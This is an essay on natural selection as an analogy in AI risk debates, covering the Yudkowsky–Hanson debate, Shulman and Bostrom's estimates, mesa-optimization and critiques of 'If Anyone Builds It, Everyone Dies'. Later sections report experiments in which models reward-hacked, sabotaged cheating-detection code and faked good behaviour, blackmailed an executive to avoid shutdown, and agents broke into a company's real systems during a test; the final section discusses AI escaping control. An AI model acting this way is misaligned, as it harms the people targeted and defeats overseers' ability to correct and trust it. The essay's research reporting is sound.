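Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not sped up his engineering enough to sustain another round of improvement. Hanson asked him to define, in a simple model, where a small effect ends and a "tremendous" one begins. The request was reasonable because, without that definition, anyone could respond to a failure to take off by saying that the feedback was too weak.

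Commenting on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Hanson raised a related doubt: some systems are just "a mass of details" and can only be mastered by mastering the details. If intelligence is like this, an AI that can rewrite itself would still have to find thousands of small improvements, much as natural selection does, though it might find them faster. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are separate questions.

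The two also disagreed about how evenly the gains would spread. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners and losers. He attributed the smaller differences mainly to information leaking between competitors. Unlike a fox, which can't copy a rabbit's genes, a firm can often copy a rival's design, and AI developers might do the same.

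Hanson also objected more generally to Yudkowsky's concepts. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, one of his posts in the debate, he argued that people should show that a new abstraction works on many familiar cases before applying it to a rare and distant one. Natural selection easily passes this test, since biologists have applied the theory to many organisms. The idea of recursion in an AI had passed no comparable test, and the success of natural selection in biology is not evidence for it.

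In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson argued that if many powers compete in the future, natural selection will continue to act, and its effects can help predict what future creatures will want. One result was that selection favors creatures that value the success of their whole lineage on a logarithmic scale, which makes them avoid gambles that affect all their relatives at once. For example, if a lineage has an even chance each generation of tripling or shrinking to a quarter of its size, it grows on average by a factor of 1.625 per generation. But one good generation and one bad one together multiply it by 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, so nearly all such lineages dwindle. A cautious lineage that grows by 10% every generation will almost always overtake them.

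This argument is closer to Bostrom's 2004 argument than to Yudkowsky's because it treats selection as a process that shapes the AIs, rather than as an example of a mindless designer. It also requires lasting competition, whereas Yudkowsky thought one AI might gain a large enough lead to end the competition.

### Does the example fall to his own objection?

In *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky attacked the assumption that things which look alike will behave alike. For example, an alchemist who puts yellow lemon glazing on lead doesn't get gold. Yudkowsky proposed testing a prediction by asking how shocked one could justifiably be if it failed. Astronomers could justifiably be shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, but someone who expected house prices to rise next year because they hadn't fallen in the past 20 years could not justifiably be shocked if they didn't rise.

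He was especially suspicious of claims that a machine will do something because it resembles something else that does it. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but their calculations were about air and lift, and their plane would have flown just as well if birds had never existed. Even one internal difference can ruin an analogy between complicated things. Two identical programs give identical results on identical data, but if a single bit of the data changes, the results may have nothing in common.

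Hanson asked in the comments whether this was more than advice to prefer better analogies, meaning those that compare fundamental features. A reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, an earlier post on the same theme, pointed out that one can dismiss any comparison with past cases as a surface similarity. The reader added that forecasts based on the inner details of a case are usually no better than forecasts based on similar cases.

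Yudkowsky's own use of natural selection looks vulnerable to this objection. He rejected reasoning from the brain to neural networks and advised against evolving an AI, yet he kept returning to evolution when he wrote about AI.

The objection doesn't apply to part of his use of natural selection. Birds prove that something heavier than air can fly, although they don't prove that a machine with flapping wings will. In the same way, the human brain proves that a mindless process can produce a brain. This inference doesn't depend on any likeness between natural selection and AI, because natural selection has already produced a brain.

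The existence proof does not by itself show that engineers can do the same, that their AI will be indifferent to people, or that it will improve quickly. In *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky imagined asking someone who planned to match the brain's computing power to explain the plan without mentioning the brain. Arguments about AI can be tested in the same way by leaving out evolution. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot passes this test, since it never relied on evolution. The argument about indifference also passes if it claims only that a system has no reason to protect what its goals leave out. The claim that intelligence will keep improving without exponentially greater effort fails, because Yudkowsky's evidence for it was the history of human ancestors.

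### Could engineers repeat what evolution did?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that since evolution produced human intelligence, engineers could probably do so before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined two versions of this argument. In the first, the success of a blind process shows that the problem is not extremely difficult, so clever engineers should be able to solve it by some method. In the second, engineers repeat evolution by running an evolutionary program on a fast enough computer.

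The first version of the argument from evolution assumes that engineers can do without great difficulty whatever evolution can do without great luck. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this optimism about engineers needs support from outside the argument. They added that if the outside evidence were strong enough, the argument from evolution would be unnecessary.

"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates the computing power required for the second version of its evolutionary argument, in which engineers produce intelligence by simulating evolution on computers. The estimate counts only the evolution of nervous systems and leaves out that of cells, since engineers can run a computer on electricity without reinventing the chemistry of life.

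The count begins with insects, which dominate animal life on land by weight. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, makes 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom raised this to 10²⁵ to allow for all other animals. Humans before agriculture hardly affect the total, since fewer than 10⁷ people with under 10¹¹ neurons each had fewer than 10¹⁸. To fit a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, the computer must work 10⁹ times faster than life did. The required speed is therefore

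10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c = 10³⁴ × c,

where c is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second. It depends on how much detail matters:

| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Computer speed required (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that treat groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1,200,000 | about 10⁴⁰ |
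| Neuron with many separate compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although their inputs yield 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, just enough to reach 10³¹. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and 10⁴⁴ almost 190. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a century would not be enough, which is correct for the whole range only if it starts at 10³⁴ rather than 10³¹.

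Engineers could avoid much of natural selection's waste. Most selection does not favor intelligence, and a bigger brain uses energy and takes longer to mature. Much selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep arising. An engineer could reward intelligence directly and set gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With the very simple neuron, a reduction of 5 leaves 10³², which is far out of reach, while a reduction of 25 leaves 10¹², a ten-thousandth of what the K computer could already do. The estimate also omits the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for this version to work, but the size of the savings is too uncertain to rule it out.

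### The planets without observers

Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compared the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Our existence may not help us choose between the two because, as Bostrom had noted in 2004, observers never find themselves on planets where intelligence did not evolve. If the second hypothesis were true, Yudkowsky's quintillion (10¹⁸) planets would be far too few to expect intelligence on any of them.

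How much this matters depends on a dispute about how observers should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom introduced the two main positions with a thought experiment about a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails. That favors heads by 100 to 1, so its probability is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favors hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the first effect and leaves the probability at one half.

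The Self-Sampling Assumption, applied to planets, makes our existence uninformative about how easily intelligence evolves, because every civilization finds that its ancestors evolved, whether that was easy or hard. The Self-Indication Assumption favors easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, since easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Other evidence could hardly outweigh such a factor. Someone might reasonably distrust a principle that settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

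For people who accept only the Self-Sampling Assumption, Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that observers would not be bound to find. For example, complex learning evolved more than once, but observers could have found that it evolved only once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses later developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently.

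This makes it unlikely that extraordinary luck was needed to get from a primitive nervous system to an animal as clever as a crow. But the wormlike ancestor may have had some rare feature that all its clever descendants inherited, or the step from a crow's abilities to a human's may have required such luck. Shulman listed both possibilities in the slides for a talk, along with the simpler reading that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.

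The timing of evolution provides another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter considered "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Suppose that Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in all and that intelligence appeared with 1.1 billion left. Among planets where it appears at all, the share where it appears this early is then

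(4.4/5.5)ⁿ.

If seven hard steps are all completed in the available time, the chance that at least a fifth of that time is left over is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom took from a calculation by Hanson. The chance falls to about 1% for 20 steps and about 2 in 10 billion for 100. Hundreds of hard steps would almost always have used up nearly all the available time.

A few hard steps remain possible, and Carter thought the timing also counted against very easy evolution. If intelligence usually took far less than four billion years to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. But under the model, probably at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If evolution did depend on extraordinary luck, most of it probably came much earlier, perhaps in the origin of life or of complex cells, which engineers can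 bypass. Engineers would face a more serious obstacle if the lucky step was the evolution of the first neurons, since simulated neurons may leave out something that matters.

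## 2019 to 2026: natural selection as a model for training neural networks

In 2008, Yudkowsky assumed that people would design AI. From 2012 onward, the leading systems increasingly came from training instead. Engineers chose the general layout of a neural network and a way to score its output, and an automatic procedure found the numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. Nobody could read a network's goals from its weights. Yudkowsky had thought that engineered AI wouldn't depend on small working steps, as natural selection does, and that it would contain unintended designs only if its builders didn't understand their method. But training proceeds by small steps, and the people who do it understand the method much better than the result. Writers on AI risk therefore began to use natural selection as a model of how people make AI, as well as an example of a powerful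 designer without a mind.

The automatic procedure is gradient descent. Take a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input. Given the input 2, it should answer 6, but w is 1, so it answers 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error at this point is −16, which means that raising w will reduce the error. The rule for each step is

w′ = w − η × (slope of the error),

where η is a small number that the engineers choose. With η = 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the answer to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and each step can adjust all of them. They first learn to predict the next piece of a text. Further training often uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable if they earned a high score.

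### Brains as the product of an outer search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary that many later writers use. It distinguishes what a system has been optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possibilities using an objective that it represents explicitly.

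This definition is much narrower than the one from the 2000s, which was based only on results. It excludes Hanson's stone at the bottom of the hill, since a stone does no searching. Taken strictly, it also seems to exclude natural selection, which contains no representation of fitness. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimizer only "to a first approximation".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls gradient descent a *base optimizer* and the score it improves the *base objective*. If the trained network itself makes plans and picks the ones that best serve some goal, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* and the goal is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The paper uses evolution as an example. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out routines that selection produced, but humans also make plans, and their goals differ from increasing the frequency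 of their genes. A decision not to have children, for example, may serve a person's goals well even though it scores badly on evolution's criterion.

A developer can therefore fail in two ways. The score may not capture what the developer wanted, which Hubinger and colleagues call a failure of outer alignment, or the network's own goal may differ from the score, which they call a failure of inner alignment. They imagine an agent trained to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same score. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the agent that seeks red things would go to the chair, as competently as the other would go to the door.

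Hubinger and colleagues didn't claim that every network has a goal. A network that classifies photographs probably doesn't search for anything, and they thought researchers had a very poor understanding of when training would produce a planner. They were also cautious about the comparison with evolution, which later writers relied on more heavily. In a footnote, they called evolution an "evocative analogy" that they didn't expect to survive close scrutiny, and to some extent an existence proof.

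### "You Don't Get What You Train For"

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that anyone who builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" will kill everyone on Earth. Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies on evolution for much of its argument.

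The argument starts from the gap between what evolution selects for and what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares say this gap exists because selection produced whatever was easiest to produce. An online supplement to the chapter, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gives squirrels as an example. Selection could find an urge to hide nuts much more easily than a brain that stores them as part of a plan to have descendants. The urge works well enough, though a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide.

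The next step in the argument is that gradient descent also reinforces whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, whether or not the programmers intended it. The supplement's example is flattery. Training a chatbot on users' approval can reinforce either helping users or getting them to say it helped, and some chatbots have flattered people who were losing touch with reality.

Such a mismatch may matter little at first. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of the taste for sweet and fatty food, saying that what people pursued differed only slightly from what had helped them until new technology made the difference large. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same to happen when an AI becomes much more capable than its makers. They conclude that nobody will be able to predict a mature AI's preferences, that these will almost certainly differ from ours whatever the training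 method, and that human extinction would follow as a side effect.

The history of taste buds isn't enough to support the book's conclusion that disaster is nearly certain. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases one of the book's premises as the claim that you can know how selection or training shaped a mind and still know little about what it will want elsewhere. Taken alone, this is a reason to be unsure. The book's conclusion also depends on the claim that very few of the goals training could produce would leave room for people. Evolution is one example of a process whose product didn't adopt the selection criterion as its goal, and one example can't show what share of possible goals would leave room for people.

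### How alike are the two processes?

The likeness between selection and gradient descent is partly exact. If a gene with a constant advantage s has frequency p, its change in one generation is

p′ − p = p(1 − p) × s/(1 + ps).

The last factor is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness, since average fitness here is 1 + ps. Selection therefore moves the frequency in the direction that raises average fitness, as gradient descent moves a weight in the direction that lowers the error, and the size of the step depends on how much variation is left. Buckman argues more generally in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. He regards the calculation used in training as a vastly more efficient way to get the same update.

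One of the assumptions is that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what the others are doing. Where it does, as among the cooperators and defectors whose average payoff fell from 3 to 1, selection can go steadily downhill. The processes also differ in ways that the equation leaves out:

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Gene frequencies | Gene frequencies | The weights of a network |
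| Link to behavior | Genes help build a brain, which then learns | The same | The weights produce the behavior |
| Feedback | Births and deaths, over a lifetime | The breeder's choice, once a generation | After each batch of examples |
| Content of an update | Who left how many offspring | Which animals bred | A separate correction for each weight |
| Who picks the surroundings | Nobody | The breeder, in part | The developers |
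| Who picks the criterion | Nobody | The breeder | The developers |

The second row matters most to critics of the comparison. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, and Yudkowsky's figure for the brain was a hundred trillion synapses. That is one bit for about every 17,000 synapses, even if the genome encoded nothing else. Selection can make people like sugar, but it cannot set the particular connections that hold a person's opinions about lending money, whereas gradient descent changes a neural network's connections directly.

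The number of updates matters less than how much information each one uses. About 240,000 human generations fit into the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion pieces of text in batches of up to 3.2 million, or roughly 94,000 updates. But each of those updates adjusted 175 billion weights using millions of known right answers, while a generation of animals supplies only a record of who reproduced.

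Gradient descent shares some of selection's shortsightedness. Suppose a network's answer is the product of two weights, a and b, and should be 1. The slope for b is proportional to a, so if a is zero, changing b does nothing, much as gene B was useless without gene A. Engineers avoid this by starting with small random weights. If a and b both start at 0.1 and η is 0.1, then after 16 steps both exceed 0.9 and the answer has risen from 0.01 to 0.85. Under selection, one gene would have had to become common before the other gained much. Training can therefore assemble parts that depend on each other faster than selection can, though neither process involves planning.

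### Learning within a lifetime

Because a genome differs from a brain, several critics compared training a network to what happens in a child's brain after birth, rather than to evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that people will mostly write the learning algorithm themselves, even if they tune its settings by trial and error. Evolution had to discover the brain's way of learning, whereas AI developers start with a learning algorithm that they wrote and can read.

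In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope used this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* to attack Soares's forecast of a "sharp left turn", at which an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to new areas while its good behavior did not. Human history looks like a precedent, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft with hardly any change to their brains. Pope's explanation is that what each person learned used to be lost when they died, and knowledge accumulated once people could pass on a useful share of it.

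A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let each generation learn one unit for itself and receive a share r of what the previous generation knew. Knowledge then settles at

1/(1 − r)

units. That is 2 units if r is one half and 100 if r is 99%, with the same brains throughout. AI training, Pope argues, never had this handicap. Developers do not spend their computing power on millions of short-lived learners and then delete them. They put it into one large model, so the human jump is no reason to expect another.

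This is a good answer to the forecast of a sudden jump, but it does not address the claim that a system selected for one goal may end up pursuing another. Defenders of the comparison say that this claim was always the point and that the genome is a side issue. Critics reply that a lesson from natural selection applies to training only if the two processes share the mechanism that produced it, and that calling both "optimization" does not make them alike. In 2008, Yudkowsky had made much the same criticism of other people's analogies.

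Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the outcome. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. In their view, it would not be surprising if that network's quirks were hard to predict from the criterion used to train the algorithm, but this is little evidence about how well developers can predict a network they train directly, on data they know. To support their claim that "you do get what you train for", they give the example of a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, and who will very probably think so too.

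The example is less reassuring than they suggest. The same child may also lie to its parents and bully its brother, though its elders condemn both. Children learn values with a brain that evolved to find some things rewarding, whatever anyone teaches them. In place of those evolved rewards, a network has the score its developers choose and whatever it picked up from human text. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the developers choose.

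*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a stronger version of the objection about genomes, arguing that no genome of reasonable size could make every adult want something as abstract as genetic success, however the person grew up. If the task was impossible for selection, its failure is very weak evidence about a method that can set the weights one by one. The post grants only that selecting things by some criterion *can* produce something with other goals. It also argues that such broad comparisons were reasonable around 2005, when there was little other evidence, but that evidence from trained systems should now outweigh them. It likens relying on them today to estimating the casualties of a current war from the average of past wars.

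Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their case depends on the details of biology. According to their list of resources for chapter 4, the chapter itself discusses how gradient descent differs from natural selection. In the supplement they call shallow, squirrel-like drives just one way things could go wrong, and expect *any* method of growing a superintelligence to run into complications, "including methods that have no direct parallel in biology". This protects their conclusion from Pope's objection. But if the differences between the processes don't matter, evolution is mainly an illustration, and the claim that every method will fail needs other support.

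### Do eight billion people count as a success?

Jacob Cannell accepted the comparison but denied that evolution had failed. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measured success by the number of copies of human genes in existence. By his estimate, humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape. He argued that contraception does not undermine this result, because only the total number of copies matters. If intelligence usually led species to stop breeding, he added, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that had done so.

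Readers objected that selection does not favor large populations. A gene spreads if it gains on its rivals within the population, even if it makes the population smaller, as the defectors did. People know they could spread their own genes much more than they do, and they choose not to. Cannell answered that groups and species compete too, and that humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure.

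Cannell's critics are right about what selection favors, but his question is closer to the one that matters for AI. People need the things they care about to survive the rise of AI, whether or not an AI values its training score. So far, human genes have survived the rise of human intelligence very well, because pursuing food, sex and children still led to more copies of them, not because anyone was trying to preserve them. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist says this could end if people could move their minds into computers, since they would then have little reason to keep their DNA.

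The missing ruins are weak evidence. They reflect a lack of trials rather than repeated success, since no other species on Earth seems to have reached human technology. Cannell noted that if the human trial had gone badly enough, nobody would be here to ask about it.

### Breeders, dogs and tigers

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an American AI alignment researcher, called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training because people can shape training deliberately. He thought animal breeding was a better one. If humans were bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he expected them to turn out that way across the current range of human abilities. If careful breeders stayed in charge throughout, he thought the process might break down only far beyond that range, which leaves the outcome for a superintelligence uncertain.

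In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead give the developers of modern AI the role of natural selection, since people reward behavior without knowing what structures produce it. A breeder doesn't know that either, but a breeder has a result in mind, looks at the animals and changes the test when they turn out badly, as Muir did with his hens. Nobody does this in natural selection. Christiano's description fits current practice better on this point.

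Later writers used the example of dogs, which people bred from wolves and which seldom attack their owners. A network is easier to shape than a dog in several respects. Breeders have to work with traits that already occur in the species, and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* can't imagine anyone breeding an animal to speak perfect English. Developers can also specify the right response in billions of situations, whereas evolution selected only for passing on genes. Still, the example of dogs is not entirely reassuring, because a superintelligent dog that loved its owner might decide that it could create a better owner.

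One reply is that a breeder controls only what the breeder checks. Pugs, which breeders selected for their faces, have trouble breathing. Similarly, tigers are bright orange and still catch deer because deer can't tell orange from green, so anyone who judged tigers by what deer notice would miss their color. AI developers may also have blind spots, and a network, unlike a dog, has no long history as a familiar animal to limit how strange it can be in ways they don't check.

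The pessimist in the dialogue argues that if a future that people can survive requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, only one set of goals in about 10³⁰ will do, and a little human-like behavior accounts for only a few of those bits. The optimist doubts that so few sets of goals would work. But a large number of training examples isn't enough to determine which goal is right. A million mazes with red doors can't provide any information about whether the agent should seek doors or red things, but a single maze with a blue door can. If 1% of the training mazes had blue doors, an agent that sought red things would lose points in those mazes, and gradient descent could correct it.

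Pope had made a similar point about ice cream, according to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. There was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution could not punish people for wanting it, but developers can penalize an AI for doing what they don't want. This gives developers, like breeders, an advantage over natural selection, but only for unwanted behavior that somebody thinks of in time.

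How a network generalizes beyond its training examples therefore matters a great deal. The optimist notes that networks tend to learn simple rules. Researchers who analyzed a network trained to add numbers on a clock face found that it calculated the answers rather than memorizing them. Simplicity would help with friendliness if the simplest rule that fits the data is the one the developers meant, but in the maze, "seek red" may well be simpler than "seek doors".

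A further safeguard has no obvious equivalent in evolution. Reinforcement learning for chatbots often includes a penalty for straying from the network's earlier imitation of human text. In the standard version, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

(earlier probability) × e^(r/β),

where r is the answer's reward and β the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that earns 1 point more than the others becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to them. If the network would originally have given it once in a billion tries, it will now do so about once in 45,000. Strange strategies stay rare as long as the penalty is strong, but developers can weaken it or leave it out.

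### Experiments on trained models

Evidence from AI systems is more direct than evidence from squirrels. In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model that had finished its first stage of training documents or instructions describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where these tricks worked.

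The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also behaved badly in ways that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear well-behaved. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

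Adding a line to the model's instructions during training that said cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in nearly every case.

The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, because rewarding a high score produced tendencies that nobody had asked for. But the remedy has no close parallel in natural selection. A gene that makes a hen peck her neighbors spreads at the same rate whether or not anyone calls pecking wrong. The effect of rewarding an act in the model depended on whether the instructions presented the act as wrong, presumably because the model had learned from human writing what sort of character cheats. That is closer to how people think about themselves than to anything in population genetics. The study can't show how often ordinary training produces such tendencies, because the researchers supplied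 the tricks and chose tasks that allowed them.

Anthropic had published a different kind of test in June 2025. It had 16 models from several companies handle email for a fictional firm. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately ruled out less harmful options. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 stated whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it called the situation real and 7% of those where it called it a test.

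In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail by Claude Opus 4 among six kinds of incident that they think a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognizably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that the incidents are rare in ordinary use. The blackmail test gives little support to either side, because a model imitating cornered characters in fiction might send the same email as a model that has acquired a goal of its own. A human motive also wouldn't make the blackmail less threatening to its target. The test does show that good conduct in training can fail in a situation the training didn't cover, which is all that the door in the maze was meant to illustrate.

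Barnett and colleagues also wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting against humanity. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in fell far short of a plot against humanity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers.

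Evolution would be a poor guide to this behavior. Selection produced people who like sugar but take no interest in how much their genes spread, whereas these agents were preoccupied with the thing that would judge them. One incident can't establish what the agents wanted, or whether training had given them a lasting interest in scores, but it does suggest that a trained system can err by caring too much about the criterion as well as too little.

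### Will AI systems themselves undergo selection?

Another dispute is about competition among finished systems. In 2023 the American AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI products and favor selfish ones. By "selfish" he meant behavior that spreads a system at other people's expense, whether or not the system intends it. Lewontin's three conditions seem easy to satisfy, since AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy the successful designs more. Hendrycks imagined a firm that tells its AI never to break the law and a rival that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to win business.

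This is closer to Bostrom's 2004 argument than to the comparison with gradient descent. Even if training worked perfectly in every company, competition might still determine which of the resulting systems multiply.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine*, though by Boudry's account Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. They argue that wild animals are selfish because they evolved by *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses which animals reproduce. When people choose, the outcome depends on what they want, and breeders have often wanted meek and obedient dogs.

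They add that AI systems have untidy lines of descent. Companies borrow ideas across product lines and replace whole designs at once, while natural selection works mostly on small changes that pass from parent to offspring. Engineers also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. These differences weaken the comparison with wild animals, but guided selection can still produce dangerous results. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could fully control how its drones reproduce and still pick the deadliest ones.

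Hendrycks's strongest point is that no company may intend the overall result. A small model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that ruthless systems gain 5% on the others in each generation of products, and that developers or regulators detect and withdraw a share c of them. The ratio of ruthless to scrupulous systems then changes each generation by a factor of

1.05 × (1 − c).

If c is 10%, the factor is 0.945 and the ruthless systems dwindle. If c is 3%, the factor is about 1.02 and the ratio doubles roughly every 38 generations. The threshold is a little under 5%. In effect, Boudry and Friederich expect oversight to keep c above that threshold, while Hendrycks expects competition to push it below.

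A system that understood the test might hide its ruthlessness, which would lower c. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes what it should explain, because a system has no reason to hide selfish aims unless it already has some. That is a fair reply to the claim that natural selection would create selfishness, but it doesn't help if training has produced unwanted goals in some other way. They say that their argument doesn't rule out disasters of that kind.

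Both sides agree that AI systems that escape human control would be dangerous. Animals that regain control of their own breeding go feral, and Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers and money. Some researchers may also deliberately build systems that evolve. The NESS (2026), a skeptics' society, reported in April on a paper about such systems, and thought their most predictable trait would be selfishness, with a tendency to cheat and manipulate. Even then, blind selection might not last long, because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, an AI clever enough to escape might also be clever enough to plan its successors, as a breeder does.
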